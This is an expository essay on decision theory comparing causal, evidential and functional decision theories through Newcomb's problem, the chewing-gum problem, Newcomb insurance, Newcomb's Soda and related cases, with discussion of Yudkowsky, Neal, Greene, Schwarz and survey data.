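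Oesterheld and Conitzer then give the buyer a chance to cancel the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to what he will do on Tuesday, but he knows how he makes decisions. He foresees that he will buy one of the boxes and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays to cancel. He has lost 20 cents for certain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A set of offers that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If he makes a mistake, it is in what he would do on Tuesday. An evidential agent who knew on Monday that she would be a causal agent on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

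### Can a causal agent refuse the boxes?

The seller can still profit if she correctly predicts which box a causal agent will buy only 60% of the time, instead of 75%. She can put $2.25 in the box she expects him not to buy. He will value at least one box at about $1.12 or more, but the box he buys will be worth 90 cents on average. This weakens the defence that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough to profit from him. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that people are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by studying its opponents' past moves had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, anyone who had its code could predict its choice perfectly.

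Tossing a coin to choose a box could make the buyer unpredictable. But CDT doesn't require him to toss one, because he always considers at least one of the boxes at least as good as the toss. A causal agent who broke ties alphabetically would be as easy to exploit as before. The seller might also empty the boxes if she saw him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose the money, so a causal agent would choose a box in the usual way.

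Solomon's defence concerns the Frustrater, a similar case by Spencer and Wells in which the agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and the boxes hold $100 between them. If the Frustrater expected her to take one box, all $100 is in the other, and if the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. At least one box is always worth $50 or more to a causal agent, yet many people would take the envelope. Solomon regards this as ordinary risk aversion, which raised problems for decision theory before CDT existed. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the alternative is a safe $40, but less so against Oesterheld and Conitzer, who stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral. People may refuse the seller's boxes in that case simply because they expect to lose money.

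A causal agent might instead follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. Refusing both offers is better than paying the 20 cents, so he would avoid the sure loss. But this doesn't help him with the original offer, where he makes only one decision. It also makes his choices depend on odd details. Suppose a predictor examines someone on Friday for a Newcomb problem on Saturday. If the policy is whatever she would have committed to before her first decision, having an unrelated choice to make on Thursday about whether to eat a peppermint could change how many boxes she should take.

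A more promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each box. He could consider a range of probabilities, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its expected utility on the least favorable of them. He would then refuse both boxes. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and chew gum, since chewing is better even if he assumes the worst about his genes. The drawback is that he would no longer maximize expected utility with one set of credences, as the other versions of CDT require.

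The remaining defence is that making money isn't a good test of a theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other, and describes a case with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can earn the most in every situation, because somebody could always reward people for using a rival theory. They object to the buyer paying when he could have walked away with his dollar. They also admit that successive choices are tricky evidence. A causal agent will pay to commit himself to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines him, then take both boxes afterwards, and an evidential agent will change her mind in a similar way if she can see into the boxes. In those cases, the agent changes course because he has lost any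 influence over the prediction or she has learned what the boxes contain, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

The single offer is harder for a causal agent to explain away because he alone is responsible for buying the box, whereas he can blame the 20 cents on a future self he doesn't control.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, with its bet on the prediction after the choice of boxes, turns a favourite causal argument against CDT. Causal agents tell people who take one box that they could have done better, whatever the predictor did. Ahmed constructed the problem to show that one can say the same to causal agents. These are the combined payoffs:

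| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Since the agent knows she will later bet that the prediction was right, she compares only the first and third rows when she chooses her boxes. Taking one box is better if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected it, and otherwise taking both is better. As with Pruss's flavours, expecting to make either choice gives her reason to make it. Yet whichever she chooses, another row would have paid her more in both columns.

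If she could choose a whole row at once, dominance would rule out every option except a certain $75 and a gamble on $175 or −$25. The gamble would look worse the more she leaned towards it, because she would become more confident of losing, and better the more she leaned away. So with the same payoffs, her choice is self-supporting if she makes it in two steps but self-undermining if she makes it in one.

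*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the causal agent by arguing that she controls only her present choice, and that her future acts should be treated like those of another person. Two prisoners who both confess would each have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither can be criticized for this, because neither could have brought it about alone. Similarly, an agent who takes one box would have made more by taking both and betting against the predictor. But if she took both, she would still bet on the predictor afterwards and end up with $25.

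This is a good answer to Ahmed's charge, and it leaves the original argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes intact, because in that problem the agent controls the whole of the better alternative. It is still strange that she should act differently depending on whether she makes two choices together or a moment apart, with no new information in between. The post acknowledges this puzzle and concludes that what it is rational to plan can differ from what it is rational to do when an agent can't choose a plan.

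### Could anyone run the experiment?

Neal thinks a predictor could run an ordinary Newcomb problem by sorting people into categories and using statistics about how people in each category choose, but that nobody could run Newcomb insurance this way.

His argument follows an agent choosing between the certain $75 and the gamble. A display shows "1" or "2" for the number of boxes she will take, and a button switches it. A bell tells her when ten minutes remain, but she doesn't know exactly when her choice will become final. Whenever she thinks the predictor probably expected one box, she switches to two. That makes her think he probably expected two, so she switches back. She keeps pressing the button while hovering around the point where she thinks the two predictions are equally likely. When the time runs out, the number on the display depends on things like a stray thought about dinner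 or an uncomfortable chair.

Statistics about categories of people won't predict that. If her final choice is independent of the prediction, and she is 50% confident of each prediction, then she should be 50% confident that the predictor was right, however likely she is to take one box. But the problem requires her to be more than 75% confident, which she can't be. Forbidding her to choose at random wouldn't help, because she never decided to. She was only following CDT, and Neal concludes that forbidding the result would mean forbidding CDT itself.

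A predictor might still succeed by simulating her thoughts in complete detail. Neal argues that the simulation could then be conscious too, and she wouldn't know whether she was the person or the simulation, so her choice might cause the prediction. If so, both CDT and EDT recommend that she take one box and bet that the prediction was right, for $125. Neal doubts that even a simulation could predict her choice, because her deliberation is so unstable that it would magnify the smallest error.

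The argument is convincing for an agent who chooses among whole plans, but Ahmed's criticism is mainly about an agent who foresees her later bet. She has no reason to keep pressing the button, because the more she leans towards either choice, the better it looks. Neal wonders whether someone who reflected on this would let her first impression decide. If she did, a predictor who knew which sorts of people lean which way might foresee her choice well enough.

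Neal suggests exploring whether his argument extends to Oesterheld and Conitzer's two boxes. Their buyer goes back and forth in the same way. However, the seller needs only a very small advantage if she adjusts the amount in the boxes, so Neal would have to show that the buyer's last-minute switching removes any pattern in his choices. The rock-paper-scissors results suggest that it often wouldn't, at least in people. A buyer who always followed a coin flip would be safer, but CDT doesn't require him to do that.

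## Is the chewing-gum problem the same kind of problem as Newcomb's?

Many people would take one box in Newcomb's problem and would also chew the gum. In his 1969 essay, Nozick favored taking both boxes, but he feared that his arguments would not convince everybody. So, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he asked people who take one box how Newcomb's problem differs from the case of Joe and his father's disease. Both cases have a dominant option, one that is better whatever the facts outside the agent's control turn out to be. Nozick wanted to know what makes it right to take that option in Joe's case but refuse it in Newcomb's problem.

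Nozick did not think the matter would be settled if one-boxers had no answer, because he granted that taking both boxes is less clearly right than following dominance in the medical case. Anyone who insists that the two cases are alike therefore also has to explain why one seems so much clearer.

### The case for a single structure

Gibbard and Harper wrote that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", and the gum problem is a version of Solomon's. The parts do match up closely:

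| | Chewing gum | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Already settled | Whether she has the gene | Whether the opaque box is full |
| Dominant option | Chewing | Taking both boxes |
| What it gains her | 3 or 10 points less risk | $1,000 |
| What it is evidence of | The gene | An empty box |
| What the bad state costs her | 81 or 88 points more risk | $1,000,000 |

The causal graphs are also similar. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene influences both chewing and abscesses. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's frame of mind when the predictor examines her influences both her later choice and the contents of the box.

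*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem from Joyce that makes the likeness easier to see. On Monday, a psychologist who knows you very well offers you $1,000. He tells you that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing looks much like abstaining from gum, since the money is already either in your account or not.

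The two problems are also alike when an official gives orders to everyone. A health minister who follows evidential decision theory would order everyone to chew gum. Likewise, an official who follows the theory and gives orders after the predictor has finished work would tell everyone to take both boxes, which leaves each person $1,000 richer.

The main theories treat the two problems alike:

| | Gum | Boxes |
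|---|---|---|
| CDT | Chew | Take both |
| Simple EDT | Abstain | Take one |
| EDT with the tickle defence | Chew | Take both |

The last row assumes that the agent's self-knowledge screens off her choice from the prediction, as well as from the gene. If it does, nobody who follows one of these theories can both chew gum and take one box.

But an evidentialist might deny that the defence works for both. From a craving, the agent could learn everything about her genes that she would learn from her choice. She is much less likely to learn from it what the predictor expected, because the predictor is usually assumed to be reliable about people whatever they know of themselves. Neal explicitly requires that in a proper Newcomb problem, nothing a participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the prediction is right given each choice. Neal quotes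 a similar condition from Ahmed, who can therefore allow Susan to smoke and still recommend taking one box.

This answers Nozick without reference to causes, but only if the gum-chewer has a craving she can detect. Without one, an evidential agent again treats the two problems alike.

### Committing in advance

Yudkowsky looks for the difference before the agent faces the choice. Suppose she hears about Newcomb's experiment a week beforehand and can make an unbreakable resolution. The predictor will examine her afterwards, and is right about 99% of people whichever option they take. If she resolves to take one box, she can expect $990,000. If she makes no resolution, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. A causal agent should make the resolution, and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the chance, because resolving now will *cause* the predictor to fill the box. Later,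 with the boxes in front of her, she will wish she could take the extra $1,000.

If she were offered a resolution never to chew gum, she should refuse it even if it were free. It would not change her genes, and if her credence that she has the gene is 0.5, it would raise her risk of death from 48.5% to 55%. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision, since a causal agent would eagerly accept the commitment in Newcomb's problem but refuse this one.

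A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The two problems differ in the agent's past opportunities, because the predictor examines people after they have had time to make resolutions, whereas the gene is in place before they can make any. But by the time the agent chooses, she can no longer influence the prediction, so her position is like the gum-chewer's.

The causal agent also keeps the same preferences throughout, unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens would give him new desires. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and she makes her resolution to influence somebody else. Yudkowsky grants this, so he makes a broader objection, which he calls reflective inconsistency. An agent who uses CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, he argues, will wish that she decided in some other way. If she were an AI that could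 rewrite its own code, she would add an exception telling her to take one box. A gum-chewer who carries the gene may wish for different genes, but she has no reason to wish for a different method of deciding.

Such a wish does not always discredit the method. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you pick between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Any sensible person would then want to be someone who chooses alphabetically. The charge against CDT therefore holds only if Newcomb's problem is fairer than this one.

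### Newcomb's Soda

Evidential agents have a similar trouble in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. In a double-blind trial, a pseudo-random procedure assigns half the subjects to drink Chocolate Soda and half to drink Vanilla Soda. Each soda produces a strong but wholly subconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour, so subjects can infer the desire only from what they find themselves choosing. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000 after the trial, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

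The payoffs and correlations are those of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The soda takes the place of the gene, and because the desire is undetectable, the agent can't use a felt urge to work out which soda she drank. Simple EDT gives these values:

| | If she commits before drinking | If she chooses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | $500,000 | $900,000 |
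| Vanilla ice cream | $501,000 | $101,000 |

If an evidential agent commits to a flavor before she gets a soda, her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get, so she expects $1,000 more from vanilla. Once she has the soda, her choice is evidence about which one she got, and she expects $799,000 more from chocolate. If she foresees this, she should pay up to $1,000 to commit to vanilla in advance. A causal agent picks vanilla at either time.

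Both camps can object that deciding early and deciding late are different acts, evidentialists because the two acts give different evidence and causal theorists because they have different effects. Yudkowsky rejects both objections. He thinks a person has no good reason to care when she makes a decision if she gets the same outcome either way, and that this is true of both problems.

But his standard shifts between the two problems. In Newcomb's problem he compares groups, and people who resolved early to take one box do as well, on average, as people who decide to on the spot. By the same comparison, timing matters for the sodas, since people who committed to vanilla beforehand average $501,000 and people who choose it on the spot average $101,000. For the sodas, he instead asks what difference the timing makes to a given person, and it makes none, because her soda is the same either way.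 By that standard, though, timing can matter in Newcomb's problem, because an early resolution could have been worth a million dollars to someone the predictor expected to take both boxes. Whichever standard we choose, one camp has a fair excuse. Still, the sodas show that two problems can have identical payoffs and correlations and yet reward different commitments.

### Chocolate after all?

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum essay on Yudkowsky's paper, defends the evidential choice with a thought experiment of a million rounds in which the sodas and flavours match 99.9999% of the time. People who choose chocolate collect almost a trillion dollars in total, and people who choose vanilla collect about one billion. The essay uses this difference to suggest that the people who choose chocolate are winning.

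The essay also replies to the charge of inconsistency. If the agent alone can commit beforehand, she should commit to vanilla, but then her situation differs from that of the earlier subjects, so their record doesn't apply to her. If all the subjects committed beforehand and the 90% figures still held, she should commit to chocolate, and would choose the same flavour before and after drinking.

This second possibility is hard to make sense of. The trial assigns sodas regardless of what anyone has resolved to do, so among people who committed to vanilla beforehand, about half should get each soda. If 90% of them got Vanilla Soda, that would be an enormous coincidence, and a new subject would have no reason to expect it to continue.

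The earlier subjects' knowledge matters more. The author accepts that an agent should chew gum if the people in the gene study had never heard of the connection, because abstaining for evidential reasons would then reveal nothing about her genes. If they knew as much as she does, the author thinks she should abstain. Subjects in the soda trial presumably know how it works, so the author treats them as having reasoned about the same choice.

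One commenter objects that such subjects would not produce the correlation. If they chose by a decision theory they held before drinking, whether evidential or causal, the soda would not affect what they ate. The author replies that the soda might affect which theory a subject finds convincing. That is possible, but it doesn't apply to an agent who was a firm evidentialist before the trial and still is. She held EDT before she drank the soda, so holding it now gives her no evidence about the soda. She should therefore put the chance of a million at 50% whatever she eats, and choose the vanilla.

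The essay also describes the A,B-Game, in which a gene is as reliable as a perfect predictor. Everyone who presses button A has a gene for living to a hundred, and everyone who presses B has a gene that causes fatal cancer at about forty. The author would press A, and says that in a sense we can choose our genes. A commenter asks how an ordinary gene could do this. It would have to make people press the worse button even after understanding the choice, which suggests a gene for depression or confusion more than one for cancer. Making the correlation certain does make the gum problem feel more like Newcomb's, but it also removes the simple explanation, a taste for gum, that made the correlation believable.

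### Riches and long lives

One-boxers can defend their choice without a theory of rationality by pointing out that they end up richer. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Gibbard and Harper put the challenge to two-boxers as "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

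If two-boxers' smaller winnings count against causal decision theory, then chewers' lower survival rate seems to count against it too, since the theory recommends chewing. In the population described earlier, 80.2% of abstainers survive, but only 19.1% of chewers do.

Yudkowsky thinks one-boxers' better results are a good reason to take one box, but abstainers' better survival is a bad reason to avoid gum. He calls a problem decision-determined when everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, whatever their reasons. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds only to what people will choose. Someone who takes one box because it comes first in the alphabet does as well as someone who takes it on principle. In the gum problem, two people who both abstain can face very different risks of dying: 99% with the gene and 11% without it. Abstainers survive more often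 because fewer of them carry the gene, and a carrier gains nothing by abstaining.

A two-boxer can sort box-choosers in the same way, by whether the opaque box is full or empty. Two people who both take only that box also get very different amounts if one person's box is full and the other's is empty. Within each group, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. So Yudkowsky needs a reason to sort gum-chewers by their genes without also sorting box-choosers by what is in the box.

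Greene supplies one by asking what an experimenter would assign to people. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and see what follows. Greene proposes that decision theorists run the same kind of trial in thought, and points out that they could assign either acts or whole decision theories. Applied to the two problems, this gives four results:

| The experimenter assigns | Gum | Boxes |
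|---|---|---|
| An act, at the last moment | Chewers: 48.5% die. Abstainers: 55% die. | Two-boxers get $1,000 more |
| A decision theory, in advance | Told to chew: 48.5% die. Told to abstain: 55% die. | Told to take one: $990,000. Told to take both: $11,000. |

In the chewing-gum problem, it makes no difference whether the experimenter assigns acts or decision theories. Neither affects a person's genes, so any theory that tells people to abstain leads to more deaths. (Greene makes the same argument about Susan and smoking.) In Newcomb's problem, the two trials would give different results, because the theory a person holds when the predictor examines her affects what goes into the box. The correlation between avoiding gum and surviving would therefore vanish in either trial, while the correlation between one-boxing and wealth would remain in the trial that assigns theories.

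This is the best reason for thinking that the argument from riches applies to one problem and not the other, but it doesn't settle what to do in front of the boxes. The second trial shows which theory it is good to hold when the predictor arrives. A person who is already choosing can't change which theory she held then, and a two-boxer will say that only the first trial tests anything still open to her. Greene regards this as the real point of dispute. In his view, people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents will end up poorer. They shouldn't complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason.

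Greene also doesn't think that evidential agents' greater winnings vindicate EDT. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent can see whether the million is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. She takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and she usually finds only $1,000, as a causal agent does. Greene prefers what he calls success-first theories, on which the right rule is the one whose followers do best across all kinds of fair problems. He counts a problem as unfair if its rewards depend essentially on which theory people hold, as they would if somebody paid evidentialists a bonus. But a success-first theory that does well with transparent boxes has to recommend leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see the million. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described people who recommend this as insane.

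### Predictors and calculators

Yudkowsky meant timeless decision theory to be a single rule that recommends both taking one box and chewing gum. It treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

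They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one show 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, and it makes no sense to imagine the sum having different answers in the two places. On this view, a reliable predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning that works like the second calculator. When the agent considers taking both boxes, she should suppose that her reasoning leads to that answer wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model the day before.

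In a causal graph, FDT differs only slightly from CDT. CDT sets the act from outside and leaves everything earlier unchanged. FDT sets the output of the decision procedure, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT therefore values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. In the gum problem, the decision procedure's only arrow goes to chewing, because the gene does not cause abscesses based on a prediction of the agent's decision. Her credence in the gene is therefore the same for both options, and chewing is safer, as in CDT.

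This position adds a row to the earlier table because it recommends both chewing the gum and taking one box. It is also a direct reply to Nozick, since the prediction in Newcomb's problem, unlike the gene in the chewing-gum problem, depends on how the agent decides.

The answer depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story leaves out. Suppose the predictor only tests people for a gene that 90% of two-boxers and 10% of one-boxers carry, and leaves the opaque box empty for carriers. The agent faces the same payoffs and correlations as with any predictor who is right 90% of the time, but this version is the chewing-gum problem with money in place of health. Because the predictor doesn't model her reasoning, functional decision theory should tell her to take both boxes.

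Most real methods of prediction, such as a questionnaire, a brain scan, or a record of someone's past choices, would fall between a genetic test and a full model of the mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. But an agent whose predictor uses a questionnaire would need to know how much of the correlation comes from modelling her reasoning and how much comes from facts that are only associated with that reasoning.

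### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, and *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) includes some of the complaints from his report. He thinks the theory is wrong, partly because its advice seems terrible in some cases. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. She is very good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and you are certain never to be in this position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you *are* being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not among your options. He admits that neither side can prove its case here from neutral premises.

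In another example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have the child, and his life is then much worse than a causal agent's would be in his place.

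Schwarz uses such cases to question the claim that FDT's followers do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT's followers do better only if we also count the blackmail they avoid, and even then somebody might set out to punish them for following FDT. He adds that giving agents some pride is another way to make them resist blackmail. A causal agent who would rather face ruin than submit will refuse to pay. She would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises in a world like ours.

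Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. They limit their claim to problems in which an agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do. This excludes cases in which people punish an agent simply for following a particular theory, for the same reason that Greene sets those cases aside. It arguably excludes the case of the father too, since the son's existence depends on what somebody else did. But the limit only helps defend their claim about how well FDT performs, not FDT's advice, which is still that the son should have the child.

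A more technical objection bears directly on the chewing-gum problem. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 make 7,337. Schwarz points out that we have no good account of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false for the sake of a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that reading, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have not worked out how to handle these suppositions, and call this the main open question for their theory.

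Until they do, the theory's verdicts rest on an informal judgment about what to hold fixed. The judgment is easy in the textbook versions, where the prediction should change with the decision and the gene should stay the same. Causal theorists make a similar judgment when they decide what an act could affect, but they can test theirs by experiment. For example, they could make randomly chosen people chew gum and check that their genes stay the same. The judgment about what to hold fixed can't be tested this way, because no experiment can make a function give a different answer.

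### Predictors who could exist

Neal thinks the debate has gone wrong by leaving the predictor mysterious. As his discussion of Newcomb insurance showed, he believes somebody could run an ordinary Newcomb experiment by using statistics about categories of people to predict their choices. The statistics need not be very good, because EDT and CDT disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

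Neal illustrates how this might work with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show. The show's oracle, Cassandra, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger favor taking one box and seem to be making fun of her, but Neal points out that she chose well. She knew that most philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra had asked her nothing else. So she could work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty, and she at least got $1,000 by taking both.

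This isn't yet a proper Newcomb problem, because she knows too much. Neal fixes this by supposing that she has only just started her course and has no idea how other philosophy students choose. If she thinks she is typical, her own choice is evidence about theirs, and so about what Cassandra expected. The fix fails if she thinks she is unusual. Neal gives her an earlier career in military intelligence, and she might doubt that Cassandra's record with philosophy students tells her anything about former intelligence officers. Many people could suppose that they are among the 10% whom a 90% accurate predictor gets wrong, but it is much harder to believe that one is among the 0.01% whom a 99.99% accurate predictor gets wrong.

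In this version, being a philosophy student plays the same role as the gene. It is connected with her choice, it has already determined what is in the box, and nothing she does on the show will change it. Neal argues that anyone who pictures the process this concretely should see that taking both boxes is right, for the same everyday causal reasons that apply to other decisions.

Near-perfect prediction is another matter. Neal argues that it would require the predictor to simulate each participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps any technology. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, anyone choosing between the boxes might be the simulation, as in Newcomb insurance, and her choice would then *cause* the box to be full or empty. Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real participant to get as much as possible.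 By taking one box she gains $1,000,000 × *s* and loses $1,000 × (1 − *s*), so CDT tells her to take one box whenever *s* is above about one in a thousand. EDT agrees. (If the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that she may do best by choosing at random.)

So Neal's recommendations end up close to those of functional decision theory, although he relies on CDT throughout. Both approaches recommend chewing gum, taking one box when the predictor runs a copy of the agent's reasoning, and taking two when the predictor has only read her genes. They would disagree about a predictor whose model of her reasoning was accurate but not conscious, if such a model is possible. The agent could then be sure that she was the real participant, so on Neal's view she should take both boxes, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have her take one.

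Neal's answer to Nozick is therefore that the problems are alike in every version anyone could stage today. The versions where taking one box is right are those where the agent's choice might cause the prediction, but her choice cannot cause a gene she has had since conception.

### How people choose

A review of the book *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's report that his friends and students divided almost evenly on the problem, with each half thinking the other was being silly. Philosophers still disagree. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 31% of the 1,071 respondents to the question accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% towards two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer. (Respondents could choose more than one.) Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the figures down by field, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists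 preferred two boxes and 21% one. Its author thinks the specialists are badly wrong. The figures don't show whether they are, since people who find causal reasoning persuasive may be more likely to take up decision theory.

People outside philosophy have usually preferred one box, but their answers depend heavily on how researchers put the question. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants turned down the extra $1,000, which amounts to taking one box. In the second, 66.3% of 92 participants took the $1,000. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the predicting machine used information collected beforehand. They also tested participants' understanding with questions about outcomes in which the machine was wrong, while the first experiment had asked only about outcomes in which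 it was right. They suspect that these extra questions made most of the difference, by reminding people that the money was either already in the box or not. They also recruited the two groups through different websites, and in each experiment they excluded about 70% of those who took part, mostly for failing such checks, so the figures describe an unusually careful minority.

In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 participants who took the extra money said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. This also counts against a common picture of two-boxers. Causal theorists often say they would be glad to learn that they had taken one box, even though they think that is the wrong choice.

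These figures don't show how many people would take one box and also chew gum, because the questions were only about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky came closer by asking four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem about both it and the soda case. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, though one of them said chocolate first and then reconsidered. This is weak evidence, because there were only four people and they were friends of Yudkowsky, whose own theory recommends the answers that three of them gave. But it does show that some people combine these choices and see no conflict between them.

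In 1993 Nozick proposed that people give such mixed answers because they give some weight to evidential expected utility and some to causal. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, taking one box is better by $799,000 on the evidential calculation, and taking both is better by $1,000 on the causal one. A person will therefore take one box if she gives the evidential side more than one part in 800 of the weight. For gum, abstaining is better by 61.1 percentage points of risk on the evidential calculation, and chewing is better by 6.5 on the causal one, so she will chew unless she gives the evidential side more than about 10% of the weight. Someone who gives it 5% will take one box and chew gum.

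Yudkowsky uses the soda case against this explanation. As in Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory favors one choice by $799,000 and causal decision theory favors the other by $1,000. A person who mixes the two theories' values in any fixed proportion and takes one box must therefore also choose chocolate, but Yudkowsky's three one-boxing friends chose vanilla.
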